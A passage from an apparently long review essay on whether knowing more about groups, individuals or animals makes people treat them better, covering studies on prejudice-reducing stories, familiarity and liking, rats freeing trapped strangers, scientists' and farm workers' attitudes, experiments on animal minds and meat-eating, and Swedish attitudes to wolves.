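But a story can also make the listener feel sorry for someone, and it is hard to argue with. Kalla and Broockman point out that a voter who hears that immigrants are only a small share of the population can reply that they will still compete for jobs, but has no obvious reply to an account of a bad evening in a restaurant. In the video, the other customers take the woman's side, which also shows viewers how decent people behave. Kalla and Broockman say their experiments cannot isolate one mechanism. To find out whether the information matters, a researcher could give one group the story and another a dry list of the same events and feelings. If the list worked as well, the knowledge would probably be responsible.

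Facts may also work better alongside a story. In every doorstep conversation in the 2019 paper that included stories, canvassers also corrected misconceptions and made arguments, so nobody heard only a story. Perhaps people take in facts about a group only once they feel at ease. Pettigrew and Tropp similarly proposed that anxiety may have to fall before knowledge can reduce prejudice.

Giving people facts alone has had mixed results elsewhere. *When hearts meet minds*, a study of attitudes to refugees, reports that attempts to reduce hostility to migrants by correcting misperceptions have had contradictory results, although some did make people more welcoming. In a survey experiment on releasing prisoners, reported in *Changing attitudes and provoking action*, information alone changed nothing, but asking people to imagine themselves or a loved one in prison could make them more willing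 to write to their sheriff in support of release.

### Does knowing more about someone make people like them?

Facts about a group may do little because they are impersonal, but learning more about one individual may not help either. Norton, Frost and Ariely (2007) argued in *Less is more* that people usually like someone less as they learn more about them, although most people expect the opposite. In one of their experiments, 76 people on the MIT campus read four, six, eight or ten words describing someone, drawn at random from a list that included "polite", "reliable", "boring" and "stubborn". The more words people read, the less they expected to like the person (r = -0.23). Norton and colleagues suggested that we assume strangers resemble us until we find a difference, then tend to see each new fact as a further difference and like them less.

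They also surveyed users of a dating website about their dates. Those who had already been on a date knew more about the other person but liked them less than users who were still looking forward to one. Reis, Maniaci and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Familiarity Does Indeed Promote Attraction in Live Interaction* that the people who answered after a date had returned to the website, presumably because many of their dates had gone badly. People whose dates had gone well had less reason to return, so the survey probably overrepresented bad dates.

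Reis and colleagues thought that reading a list of words was a poor model of getting to know someone. In conversation, people choose what to reveal, explain it, and look for things they have in common. So the researchers had same-sex pairs of students who had never met ask each other two or six questions, such as what their hobbies were. Pairs who discussed six questions liked each other more. On a seven-point scale that combined liking with related feelings such as closeness, they averaged 4.17, compared with 3.55 for pairs who discussed two. In a larger experiment, 110 pairs chatted online one, two, four, six or eight times about whatever they wanted. At least one partner wanted to get in touch again in 18% of pairs after one chat and 63% after eight. Within two weeks, someone had tried to get in touch in 11% of the pairs who chatted once and 31% of those who chatted eight times.

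Reis and colleagues then tested three mediators of the effect of extra chats: how much partners felt they knew about each other, how comfortable and satisfied they were with the chats, and how responsive they found each other (roughly, how far each felt understood and supported). Each mediator could account for the effect on its own. When all three were analysed together, responsiveness and comfort still contributed clearly. Knowledge accounted for about a quarter of the effect (0.042 of 0.173), with a margin of error that included zero.

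That result adds only weak evidence against a role for knowledge. Students who felt that they knew their partner well also tended to find the partner responsive (r = 0.64), so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The contributions of the three mediators also didn't differ significantly. Reis and colleagues randomized only the number of chats, so liking someone may have made students feel that they knew and understood each other. They also asked students how much they knew about their partner without checking whether it was correct.

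Norton, Frost and Ariely (2011), in *Does familiarity breed contempt or liking?*, objected that these experiments were far from everyday life and particularly likely to produce liking. This is a fair objection to the first experiment, whose questions came from exercises designed to make strangers feel close. It applies less to the online chats, in which students talked freely, although they all attended the same university and probably had more in common than most strangers.

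The original finding has not replicated well. Horsham, Haydock-Symonds and colleagues (2025), in *Does learning more about others impact liking them?*, repeated the word-list experiment with 801 American students. About 80% expected to like a person they knew more about, as in 2007, but reading more words made no consistent difference to how much they liked the person described. Students liked someone less if the first word didn't fit themselves, but this dislike didn't grow as they read more words. An earlier team had also failed to find the effect, and *Less is often more, but not always*, by Norton and colleagues, discussed research in which more information had led to more liking. *When Does Familiarity Promote Versus Undermine Interpersonal Attraction?*, later written jointly by researchers from both sides of the debate, proposed a model that distinguishes between stages of a relationship.

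So a longer list of facts about a stranger doesn't seem to change how much people like him on average. This isn't surprising, since learning that someone is reliable should raise our opinion of him and learning that he is boring should lower it. Conversation does tend to increase liking, but people in a conversation mostly hear what the other person chooses to tell them, and they also enjoy themselves and feel understood. But Reis and colleagues mention earlier research in which people came to dislike obnoxious acquaintances more as they became more familiar with them.

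### Rats that freed strangers

Experiments on rats can also separate acquaintance from factual knowledge, because rats cannot read or hear facts about a group. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) put a rat in an arena with another rat trapped in a clear plastic tube, whose door was designed to open only from outside. The free rat had 40 minutes a day for twelve days to open the door. The researchers counted a rat as a helper if it opened the door at least three times, including on two days in a row.

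All the free rats were white Sprague-Dawleys. Some of the trapped rats were the same strain, and others were Long-Evans rats, which have black fur on the head and shoulders.

| Whom the free rat had lived with | Trapped rat | Helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Its own strain | Cagemate of its own strain | 6 of 8 |
| Its own strain | Strangers of its own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Its own strain | Long-Evans strangers | 4 of 16 |
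| One Long-Evans rat | That same rat | 5 of 7 |
| One Long-Evans rat for about two weeks, then its own strain | Long-Evans strangers | 8 of 12 |
| Long-Evans rats almost from birth | Long-Evans strangers | 5 of 8 |
| Long-Evans rats almost from birth | Strangers of its own strain | 1 of 8 |

Most rats freed strangers of a strain they had lived with and left strangers of other strains trapped in a tube. All but one of the rats that had grown up with Long-Evans rats did not help strangers of their own strain, so shared ancestry wasn't enough. The exception was the only rat in its group that had spent time with a pup of its own strain after its eyes had opened. But the groups were small, and all the rats were male. A later review, *In search of prosociality in rodents*, found that four of seven studies on strain and familiarity reported differences in how much rodents helped.

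Researchers disagree about why rats open the door. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think the free rat shares some of the trapped rat's distress and wants to end it, and that living together creates the bond that makes this possible. Others think the free rat simply wants company. *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019) found that rats opened the door more often and sooner for a cagemate than when the tube was empty, which fits both explanations. Fear may also affect whether a rat opens the door, because rats that had never lived with Long-Evans rats often fought with a Long-Evans rat once it was out of the tube.

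The rats had learned something from their cagemates, such as how a Long-Evans rat looks and smells, and perhaps that it is harmless. But they didn't need a Long-Evans cagemate to notice that a rat was trapped. Every free rat could see, hear, smell and touch the trapped rat through the holes in the tube, and alarm calls were about as frequent with familiar strains as with unfamiliar ones. Most of the inexperienced rats still didn't become helpers after spending an hour a day near Long-Evans strangers for twelve days, whereas about two weeks of sharing a cage with a single Long-Evans rat was usually enough. The rats also extended their help to strangers more readily than the Christian footballers in Iraq extended their goodwill to strangers.

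## Do people who study or look after animals treat them better?

Most of the white rats that had shared a cage with a Long-Evans rat for two weeks later freed Long-Evans rats they had never met. Many people work with animals for far longer. A primatologist may watch the same troop of monkeys for ten years, and a dairy worker may milk the same cows twice a day. If knowing other beings leads people to treat them well, primatologists and dairy workers should treat animals better than other people do.

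People who like animals often choose to study or look after them, though, and the job then gives them a reason to want the animals used in a particular way. People can also handle animals kindly and still kill them. A laboratory mouse, for example, may have a clean nest and a gentle handler but be killed after six weeks.

### Scientists who think animals feel

Scientists once had a reputation for denying that animals have feelings. John Watson and B. F. Skinner, leading twentieth-century behaviourists, thought that science couldn't study animal emotions because nobody could observe or measure them. Few researchers now seem to share that view. *Animal emotions and consciousness* (Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 100 people who study animal behaviour, nearly half of them graduate students. Almost all respondents (98%) thought that most or all non-human primates have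 emotions that shape their behaviour, and 92% thought that most or all are conscious, in the sense of being aware of their own existence. For other mammals, the figures were 89% and 73%.

The researchers who felt surest of their answers credited animals with the most:

| Animals | Researchers who thought most or all have emotions | The same, among researchers confident of their answer |
|---|---|---|
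| Mammals other than primates | 89% | 96% |
| Birds | 78% | 95% |
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | 73% | 95% |
| Fish | 52% | 81% |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 49% | 85% |
| Insects | 25% | 45% |
| Other invertebrates | 21% | 38% |

Researchers may credit an animal with more as they learn more about it, but people can also be confident without knowing much. Nearly three quarters of the researchers thought that most octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have emotions, though only two of the hundred studied these animals. Zipple and colleagues suspect that the others got this view from books and films such as *My Octopus Teacher*, or from the animals' increasing legal protection. Researchers who were unsure tended to assume that an animal had no emotions. One who credited no animal with consciousness explained, "I'm a scientist, I don't guess". People with a strong interest in animal emotions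 were also probably more likely to answer the survey. And as Jaeger, Leach and Zipple (2025) point out in *Consciousness and emotions in non-human animals*, there is no unambiguous benchmark for such beliefs, so a researcher who credits trout with more than her colleagues do is not necessarily closer to the truth.

People can believe that animals feel without treating them well. In *Science versus Human Welfare?*, Knight, Vrij and colleagues (2009) asked 372 scientists, animal welfare supporters and laypeople about the minds of 13 kinds of animal and about four ways of using animals. The scientists and welfare supporters were at opposite extremes on every measure, including how much they thought animals can think and feel, with laypeople in between. Still, the scientists thought that most of the 13 animals have at least a moderate capacity to feel. They supported medical research on animals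 but not dissection, entertainment or personal decoration, whereas the welfare supporters opposed all four.

This doesn't show that doing science made anyone more willing to use animals, because people who object to animal experiments are unlikely to take jobs that require them, and people who join animal welfare groups probably cared about animals already. Still, if professional knowledge strongly tended to produce concern, scientists should not have come last.

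In general, people who believe more strongly that animals have minds tend to object more to their use. Knight, Vrij and colleagues, in *Attitudes Towards Animal Use and Belief in Animal Mind*, found this belief to be a powerful and consistent predictor of attitudes in a group of 96 people. Scientists' views of monkeys are an exception. Ormandy and Schuppli (2014), in *Public Attitudes toward Animal Research*, describe a study in which scientists believed monkeys had minds but strongly supported medical research on them, and support for using monkeys was higher than for using dogs, cats, rabbits or mice. The scientists thought monkeys were more suitable models for medicine. Monkeys' likeness to humans makes it easy to believe they suffer, but it also makes them useful for research. *A Hierarchy of Deaths*, a study of developmental biologists, describes a similar ambiguity in earlier research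 on laboratories, where animals die in place of humans because their bodies are alike, yet people count the animals' lives as worth less.

Researchers who agree about what an animal feels can still disagree about what they may do to it. Zipple and colleagues recount a dispute over a 2022 paper on monkey mothers whose infants had been taken for another experiment. The paper's author, who had not separated them herself, studied whether the mothers would become attached to a soft toy. More than 260 researchers signed a letter arguing that the separation had caused so much suffering that publishing anything based on it was unethical. Since the study would make little sense unless monkeys can form attachments, the two sides probably agreed about much of what the mothers were like and differed over how much the mothers' distress should count against what scientists could learn.

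Knowledge can also improve treatment through the law. Since 1985, US law has required laboratories to consider the psychological suffering of primates, and Zipple and colleagues suggest that their results might justify extending this to other animals. Such a law protects a monkey even from an experimenter who doesn't care about it. But people have to care enough to pass the law, and they need not be the people who know most about monkeys.

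### Who supports experiments on animals?

In 2014 the Pew Research Center, working with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), surveyed both the association's scientists and the American public. Among the scientists, 89% favoured using animals in research, compared with 47% of the public (BioEdge). Public support had been 52% in 2009 (Pew Research Center, *Opinion About the Use of Animals in Research*). In 2026 Gallup asked a different question and found that 45% of American adults considered medical testing on animals morally acceptable, the lowest share since Gallup's annual polls began in 2001 (The Washington Times, 2026).

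The AAAS has members in every science, including fields such as astronomy that don't teach people about animals. Its members' support for animal research therefore doesn't show that people who know more about animals mind experiments on them less. Sandgren, Streiffer and colleagues compared people in different subjects at the University of Wisconsin-Madison in *Attitudes toward animals, and how species and purpose affect animal research justifiability* (2020). They asked 782 students and 942 faculty members for their views on six matters, including hunting, zoos, meat and medical research, and gave each person a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning a more protective attitude.

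| | Students' average score | Faculty's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Biological sciences | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Physical sciences | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Social sciences | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Arts and humanities | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Had worked on a research project that used animals | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Had not | 3.2 | 3.1 |

Biologists were the least protective members of the faculty, but physical scientists came close, and few of them learn anything about animals at work. Knowledge of animals therefore can't account for most of the gap between biologists and the arts and humanities faculty. A shared regard for science might explain more of it. Faunalytics' *Scientific Authority Increases Support For Animal Experimentation* describes an experiment in which people gave a fish what they believed were harmful doses of a substance. Participants who had first been put in a pro-science frame of mind were more likely to keep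 going when the fish showed signs of distress, although they had the same evidence of its suffering as everyone else.

Some of that regard for science may come before any training. The same researchers surveyed 313 students in first-year courses and found that future doctors and pharmacists already supported animal experiments more than future midwives and physiotherapists did. They suggest that deeper involvement in science strengthens this support. But first-year students have had little time to become involved, so it seems at least as likely that people with different attitudes choose different courses.

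At Wisconsin, biology students were almost as protective of animals as arts and humanities students, but biology faculty were clearly less protective than arts and humanities faculty. A career in biology may make people less protective. But students who dislike experimenting on animals may also leave biology before becoming professors, and today's professors grew up in a different generation. Only one in ten of the students Sandgren and colleagues invited took part, compared with 44% of the faculty, so the two groups may also differ in who chose to answer.

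Students who had worked on a project with animals scored 0.3 points lower than the rest, or about a third of a standard deviation. The difference remained after Sandgren and colleagues adjusted for gender, subject, year of study and vegetarianism. Among faculty, the average gap was slightly larger, but the gap that remained after similar adjustments could easily have been due to chance. People with such experience were also the most confident that research on animals helps us learn about humans. Someone can believe this without thinking that mice matter any less, but the belief may also be why some students joined a project.

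Ormandy and Schuppli cite several other surveys in which people familiar with science or animal research were more supportive of such research, and several in which they were less supportive. Experience may also replace a general attitude to animals with more specific judgements about what each species is suitable for. *A survey on the use of mice, pigs, dogs and monkeys*, conducted in Spain, found that opinions about research on mice correlated strongly with opinions about research on dogs among people who had never worked with laboratory animals (r = 0.87), but much less among people who used to work with them (r = 0.31).

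### Does training reduce students' concern?

Veterinary students are a useful group to study because most of them start out fond of animals. If their concern fell as they learned more, their original motives could hardly explain it. Most public veterinary colleges in the United States and Canada use animals in teaching for terminal procedures, which end in the animal's death, according to a review summarised by Jern (2026) in *How Veterinary Schools Use Animals For Medical Education*. The colleges' educators argue that other ways of teaching are inadequate. A student may therefore practise surgery on an animal that dies, to learn how to save many others later.

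Veterinary training may reduce concern for animals. When Elizabeth Paul and Anthony Podberscek surveyed students at two British veterinary schools around 2000, those in later years of study credited dogs, cats and cows with less capacity to feel than those in earlier years did. Men in later years also rated themselves as less empathetic towards animals than men in earlier years did, but women showed no such difference.

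Results from other courses are different. *Exploring Compassion towards Laboratory Animals*, a survey of biomedical students in Britain and China, found that those in later years were more likely to attribute consciousness and emotion to each species in the survey, from humans to fruit flies. Students who believed that rats have emotions also tended to have higher compassion scores. Among undergraduates in all subjects at Wisconsin, protectiveness hardly varied with year of study. The averages from first year to last were 3.2, 3.1, 3.1 and 3.2. These students weren't training to be vets, but many were studying biology.

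Both the veterinary and the biomedical surveys compared different students at different stages, rather than following the same students through their courses. If soft-hearted students drop out after their first dissection, those who remain will be less soft-hearted on average, even if nobody has changed. A new teacher or a change in admissions could also create differences between the stages. The gap between men and women in the British survey also suggests that knowledge isn't the only cause, since both were learning the same material.

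Even if people do become less concerned about animals, they may not treat them worse. A vet who worries less about her patients than she used to may still be better at relieving their pain than any first-year student, because she knows which drug to give and how much. Her knowledge also enables her to do things that may not help the animal, such as keeping it alive through an experiment.

### Pets, zoo animals and laboratory animals

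Ormandy and Schuppli report that pet owners tend to find animal experiments less acceptable than other people do, whereas people from rural backgrounds are often more accepting of them. They suggest that farming encourages people to think about an animal's usefulness, while keeping a pet encourages companionship. *Experience with animals, religion, and social integration predict anthropomorphism across five countries* found that people with more "urban" experience of animals attributed more consciousness and thought to them. Farmers may spend more time with animals than pet owners do, so familiarity alone can't explain these differences, and the purpose of the contact seems to matter more.

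But the evidence is all correlational. A woman may buy a spaniel because she already thinks dogs have rich inner lives, and people who grow up on farms differ from city dwellers in religion, politics and much else. How people use an animal may also affect what they believe about it. *A Global Survey on the Perception of Conservationists Regarding Animal Consciousness*, with 87 respondents, found that conservationists generally attributed more consciousness to mammals than to insects, with some exceptions. It suggests the animal's role in human life as one possible explanation.

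Zookeepers get to know particular animals well without raising them for food or experiments. Geoff Hosey and Vicky Melfi surveyed people who work in zoos and found that most believed they had formed a bond with at least one animal, usually one in their care and often a primate or carnivore. The keepers enjoyed the animals' company, and thought the animals enjoyed theirs and were easier to handle because of the bond. If they are right, the bonds improve daily care, since a tiger that trusts its keeper can have a blood test without the stress of an anaesthetic. But these are the keepers' own reports, and keepers who are good with animals may both form more bonds and provide better care.

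An animal may be killed even if its keeper has a bond with it. In February 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because his genes were already common in the European giraffe breeding programme. Other zoos had offered to take him. A keeper held out rye bread, and a vet shot Marius as he leaned forward to eat it. The staff then dissected him in front of visitors and fed much of the meat to the lions. The zoo argued that it had to make space for other giraffes to keep the population healthy, and that letting animals breed and raise their young gave them better lives than contraception would.

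The people who killed Marius knew a great deal about giraffes, including how to kill him without frightening him, much as Bell knew where to shoot an elephant. Their reason also came from concern for animals, though more for a population than for Marius himself. Somebody who loved Marius might have decided differently, but zoos don't usually leave such decisions to the keeper who feeds the animal. A keeper's affection can therefore improve an animal's life without affecting how long it lives.

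Laboratory caretakers are in a harsher position, because they know from the start that most of their animals will die. Many still become attached to them, and some develop compassion fatigue, which is exhaustion from caring for those who suffer. When Megan LaFollette and colleagues surveyed laboratory animal staff in the United States and Canada, those with more compassion fatigue also tended to report more stress or pain among their animals, and to wish they could do more to make the animals' lives interesting. These feelings suggest that the work doesn't simply make people stop caring. But a caretaker's distress doesn't keep the animals alive, because the experiment's design usually determines when they die.

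People who find the work unbearable presumably leave, so it is hard to know how the work affects those who stay. A caretaker with twenty years' experience may already have been unusually calm about death when she started. Attachment to an animal could also do some harm if it makes a caretaker put off killing the animal when it is in pain. Still, attachment probably improves the part of an animal's treatment that a caretaker controls. A technician who is fond of a particular rabbit can handle it patiently and notice early that it has stopped eating.

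### Teaching dairy workers to handle cows

None of this evidence shows what would happen if someone changed a person's beliefs about the animals in front of him. Researchers have changed such beliefs on farms, where gentle handling can be profitable. Farm animals that fear people tend to produce less. In nine studies of pigs, dairy cows and poultry, the correlation between fear of humans and productivity was negative every time, ranging from almost zero to about -0.6. Experiments, mostly with pigs, have also shown that frightening handling lowers productivity, possibly because of stress. Botheras's *Impact of Human-Animal Interactions on Farm Animal Behavior, Welfare, and Productivity* describes the sequence researchers have proposed, in which a worker's attitudes affect how he handles animals, his handling affects how much they fear people, and their fear affects how much they produce.

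The animal scientist Paul Hemsworth and colleagues tested this sequence in two randomised trials, one on 29 commercial dairy farms and the other on 94 (*The effects of cognitive behavioral intervention on the attitude and behavior*, 2002). Workers on some farms received training, while the other farms served as controls. The training was cognitive-behavioural, meaning it addressed both beliefs and habits. For example, a worker who thinks that cows move only when someone hits them needs to give up that belief and also break the habit of hitting them when he is tired and the milking is running late.

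On the 29 farms, trained workers came to hold more positive beliefs about handling cows than untrained workers did. They also used less rough contact, both in total and as a share of all the times they touched a cow. Their cows' flight distance, which is how near a person can come before the cow moves away, became shorter, which indicates less fear. Because the farms were randomly assigned to receive training, a prior fondness for cows is unlikely to explain these differences.

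The training did not work everywhere. On 36% of the trained farms, the cows' average flight distance did not fall from one lactation (the period of milking after a calf is born) to the next. Perhaps some workers changed their beliefs but not their habits, or an untrained colleague kept shouting. Cows may also take a long time to forget earlier treatment. Some of the failures could be due to chance, since flight distances vary from year to year.

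Training had no significant overall effect on milk yield in this trial. The trained farms where fear fell produced more milk than the other farms, but this is only a correlation. A well-run farm might have both workers who pay attention to their training and better feed, and the feed could account for the extra milk. The trial on 94 farms gave clearer evidence. Training significantly increased milk yield and had similar effects on milk protein and fat.

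This is the best evidence that changing the beliefs of people who work with animals can improve how they treat the animals. But it doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, because the workers also practised new habits and knew that somebody was taking an interest in how they worked. To separate these influences, researchers would need to give some workers only the facts about how cows respond to handling, and others only practice in gentler methods.

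The workers may also have learned something about cows without becoming more concerned about them. *A multimedia-based cognitive-behavioural intervention programme improves the attitude of stockpeople* reports a small trial with Dutch pig farmers that supports this. Six workers took a computer-based course with videos, and twelve workers on other farms did not. Six to eight weeks later, the trained workers' attitudes to handling pigs had improved more than the others', but their general attitudes towards pigs had not changed. With only six people trained, the trial could have missed a modest change in general attitudes. Still, we would expect these results if the course mainly taught better ways to do the job.

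Serpell (2004), in *Factors influencing human attitudes to animals and their welfare*, distinguishes two motives behind people's attitudes to animals: affect, which is roughly how they feel about an animal, and utility, which is how useful it is to them. The dairy training could have worked through utility alone, by showing workers who already wanted more milk a better way to get it.

*Human–animal interactions in livestock production* recommends training, but also suggests that farms could use tests to select workers with suitable characteristics. Farms that do this may get kinder workers, and so gentler handling, even if no individual worker has changed.

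Even on the farms where the training worked best, the cows were still kept for milk. Dairy farmers usually take a cow's calf away soon after birth and send the cow to slaughter when she no longer gives enough milk. A calmer herd and a higher yield give them no reason to change either practice. A harder test would be to teach randomly chosen farmers about the distress of cows that lose their calves, and then count how many leave the calves with their mothers for longer, even though this leaves less milk to sell.

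## Does learning what an animal is like change how people treat it?

Participants in most experiments on learning about animals have to do much less than dairy farmers would to keep calves with their mothers. Researchers tell them something about an animal's mind and then ask how wrong it would be to eat the animal, which measures stated concern rather than treatment. But these experiments isolate factual knowledge better than the dairy training did, because the groups read texts that differ only in the facts they give.

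### An invented animal, tapirs and pigs

In *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) asked 59 Americans to imagine that scientists on another planet had discovered animals called trablans. Some participants read that trablans are inquisitive, use tools and can memorise patterns to get food. The others read that trablans can do none of this. One of the scientists then suggests hunting trablans to make the team's supplies last longer, although the team has enough to eat. Of the people who had read about clever trablans, 93.5% (29 of 31) voted to leave them alone, compared with 60.7% (17 of 28) of the others. How much meat people ate made little difference. In a follow-up, Piazza and Loughnan varied how badly the scientists needed the food, and people still gave clever trablans more protection.

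So learning about an animal's mind can change what people think they may do to it, at least when the animal is imaginary and the vote has no consequences. Piazza and Loughnan then tested this with an animal that their participants ate. They gave 143 British pork-eaters a text about an animal that was either quite smart compared with dogs or less intelligent than dogs. The wording was the same whether the animal was a pig, a tapir or a trablan. Participants also read that people farm the animal for meat (in the West, in Asia and South America, or on the distant planet, respectively) and that farmers treat it brutally. They then rated how bad and how guilty they felt about eating the animal and about its treatment, and how wrong it is to eat it. The average of these ratings, from 0 to 100, measured their concern.

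| Animal | Concern if not clever | Concern if clever | Rise | Rise in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 44 | 53 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Tapir | 62 | 78 | 16 | 0.71 |
| Trablan | 54 | 77 | 23 | 1.06 |

Only the rise for pigs was small enough that it could plausibly be due to chance, and Piazza and Loughnan concluded that intelligence mattered for the other two animals but not for pigs. They think pork-eaters disregard a fact that would make them feel guilty. Participants who read about clever pigs still believed what they read, rating the pigs just as intelligent as other participants rated clever tapirs.

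However, the experiment doesn't show that the information had less effect for pigs. Each of the six groups had only about 24 people. For pigs, the margin of error ran from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 23, which includes the 16-point rise for tapirs. Piazza and Loughnan tested whether the three rises differed, and the result was not significant (p = 0.32). Differences at least this large would turn up about a third of the time even if the information worked equally well for all three animals. The experiment is better evidence that people start with less concern for pigs, since clever pigs scored about 25 points below clever tapirs.

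A third experiment compared people's own reactions with those they expected from someone else. Piazza and Loughnan told 117 people in Britain either that pigs are cleverer than dogs or that dogs are cleverer than pigs. Some participants gave their own views, while others predicted the views of John, a dog owner whose favourite food is bacon, after he came across the same information. People who read that pigs were cleverer scored 43 for their own concern, compared with 33 for those who read the opposite. The predicted scores for John were 60 and 29. This time the rise was significantly larger for John than for the participants themselves, and Piazza and Loughnan found a similar difference when they combined data from two earlier studies with 168 participants.

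People seem to expect facts about pigs to change others more than the same facts change them. If so, people may also be too optimistic when they expect knowledge to make a powerful agent kind. But some participants may have just supplied the obvious ending to a story about a dog owner who loves bacon and learns how clever pigs are.

People's own concern for pigs rose by about 9 points in each experiment. Neither rise was statistically significant alone, but the pooled result was borderline significant, so a small effect is more likely than none.

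### Which facts matter?

A larger experiment casts more doubt on the idea that people ignore facts about animals they eat. In *When is it wrong to eat animals?*, Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2020) gave 318 British students a mock scientific article about a pig, sheep, cow or chicken, or about an invented animal. The article described the animal as having or lacking sixteen characteristics, such as feeling pain or using tools. Having these characteristics raised concern for farm animals about as much as for invented ones (p = 0.62 for the difference). As with pigs and tapirs, concern was lower overall for the farm animals, at 4.7 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.5 for the invented ones.

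This study differed somewhat from the pig and tapir experiment. Most of the students were young women, a few ate no meat, and the questions covered harming an animal as well as eating it. Still, it had more than twice as many participants and found no sign of an exception for farm animals, which makes such an exception less likely.

The kind of fact also mattered. In this and three similar studies, Leach and colleagues found that people objected most to eating animals that feel pain, grieve, share food or respond to others' suffering. Tool use and a good sense of direction had much less effect. Across the sixteen characteristics, the more a characteristic increased people's belief that the animal could feel, the more it tended to raise their concern (r = 0.84). There was no such link for belief that the animal could think.

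These results suggest that believing an animal can suffer matters more to people's moral judgements than knowing what it can do. Piazza and Loughnan told people only about intelligence, so they may have underestimated how much facts about an animal can affect those judgements. An animal charity that advertises how quickly pigs learn may be using one of its weaker arguments.

### Eating an animal can change what people believe about it

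How people treat an animal can also affect what they believe about it. In 2012 the psychologist Brock Bastian and colleagues showed 66 students in Australia pictures of a cow and a lamb. The students read that one animal would move to another paddock to graze and that the other would go to an abattoir to be killed for meat. They then rated how far each animal possessed fifteen mental capacities, including pain, joy and planning. They rated the animal bound for the abattoir lower, by 0.40 standard deviations.

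In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 959 American meat-eaters, after committing to their methods and analysis in advance. On average, the animal bound for the slaughterhouse scored 4.66 out of 7 and the grazing animal 4.81, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations.

The effect is smaller than it looks from the figure of 0.30. Because each person rated both animals, Jacobs and colleagues divided the average gap between the two ratings by how much that gap varied from person to person, which was only about half a point. Ratings of a single animal varied by about one point, and dividing by that instead, as most other experiments do, gives a difference of about 0.15 SD. Everyone also rated the grazing animal first, and people may rate a second animal slightly lower for reasons unrelated to its fate,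 such as boredom. The replication supports the idea that people deny food animals' minds, but the denial was slight, and most people rated the animal going to slaughter as having nearly as much of a mind as the grazing one.

Jacobs and colleagues also asked about 32 kinds of animal, from gorillas to houseflies. On average, people attributed less mind to the kinds they were more willing to eat (r = -0.45). This link depends on which animals are included. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Possidónio, Graça and colleagues (2019), in *Animal Images Database*, found no such link in a different set with many mammals and birds. In that study, cuteness, familiarity, edibility and the capacity to feel were among the best predictors of moral attitudes.

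When people were compared with each other, however, those who credited animals in general with more mind were hardly less willing to eat them (r = -0.06), although they did expect to feel worse about it (r = 0.25). Beliefs about minds seem to help people decide which animals to eat more than whether to eat animals at all. For example, someone may refuse dog but eat prawns partly because dogs seem to have richer minds.

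### Avoiding the facts

People can also protect a habit by avoiding information about the animals it affects. *Unpalatable truths* (Leach, Piazza and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies of whether people strongly committed to eating meat avoid information about farm animals' minds. In the first, 311 British meat-eaters answered questions such as whether they would rather not know about food animals' capacity to think and feel. Those more attached to meat were more inclined to avoid the information (r = 0.26).

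The next two studies, with 429 people in Britain and the United States, included dogs to check whether that result simply meant that keen meat-eaters find animals dull. People who were 1 SD more committed to meat were 0.15 SD less interested in reading articles about clever pigs. They were just as interested as anyone else in articles about clever dogs or about pigs' mental limitations.

The last two studies measured behaviour. In them, 707 people browsed a mock website (an online butcher's shop in one study) while pop-up windows showed information about animals' minds. People more committed to eating meat closed the windows about pigs, cows and chickens sooner, but not those about dogs, cats and horses. Commitment to eating meat made no clear difference to whether people clicked a link in the windows for further information, perhaps because so few people clicked it.

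These differences are small, and most people didn't avoid the facts. On average, participants were more interested in articles about clever pigs than in articles about pigs' limitations. The studies are also correlational. But they suggest that knowledge and kindness may go together both because animal lovers seek out facts and because people who would have to give something up avoid them.

In *Beliefs about animal emotions are associated with self-reported consumer behaviors*, Kisley (2026) asked 343 American adults what they believed about animals' emotions and whether they avoided six things other than food, including leather, zoos and products tested on animals. Age, gender and education accounted for about 6% of the variation in how many of these things people avoided. Adding their beliefs about animals' emotions raised this to about 20%. But some of the belief questions asked whether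 animals' emotions matter as much as human ones, which comes close to asking people whether they care about animals.

In this group, 63% excluded none of the six animal foods that Kisley listed, too many to test a link with diet. He therefore surveyed another 251 people who had described themselves as vegetarian or vegan. Those who thought animals' emotions were more complex and genuine excluded more of the foods. Yet 31% of this second group excluded none of them, so the labels were a poor guide to what people ate. All the behaviour was also self-reported. Expecting an animal to become meat may slightly lower people's opinion of its mind, so giving up meat may raise that opinion. Part of the link is therefore probably due to diet affecting belief.

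Kisley also asked the first group where their beliefs came from. Half said their pets' behaviour had influenced them most, 21% named documentaries, and fewer than 10% named classes at school or college. More educated people attributed less emotion to animals. If people judge their own influences correctly, living with a pet shapes beliefs about animals' minds more than formal study does.

### Wolves and the people who know them best

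In a 2001 survey of four groups of Swedes, people within each group who knew more about wolves were more favourable to them (Ericsson and Heberlein, 2003, *Attitudes of hunters, locals, and the general public in Sweden*). Wolves had almost disappeared from Scandinavia by the 1970s, but about a hundred lived there by the time of the survey. Hunters in areas with wolves knew the most about them and had the most negative attitudes, so comparing only the groups can make it look as if knowledge makes people less kind.

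An invented example with 100 hunters and 100 other people shows how both can be true. Each cell gives the number who like wolves.

| | Know little about wolves | Know a lot about wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Other people | 48 of 80 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Everyone | 52 of 100 (52%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

Hunters who know a lot about wolves are 10 percentage points more likely to like them than other hunters are, and the same is true of non-hunters. But in the whole population, people who know a lot about wolves are 14 points less likely to like them, because most of these people are hunters, and hunters have other reasons to dislike wolves. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

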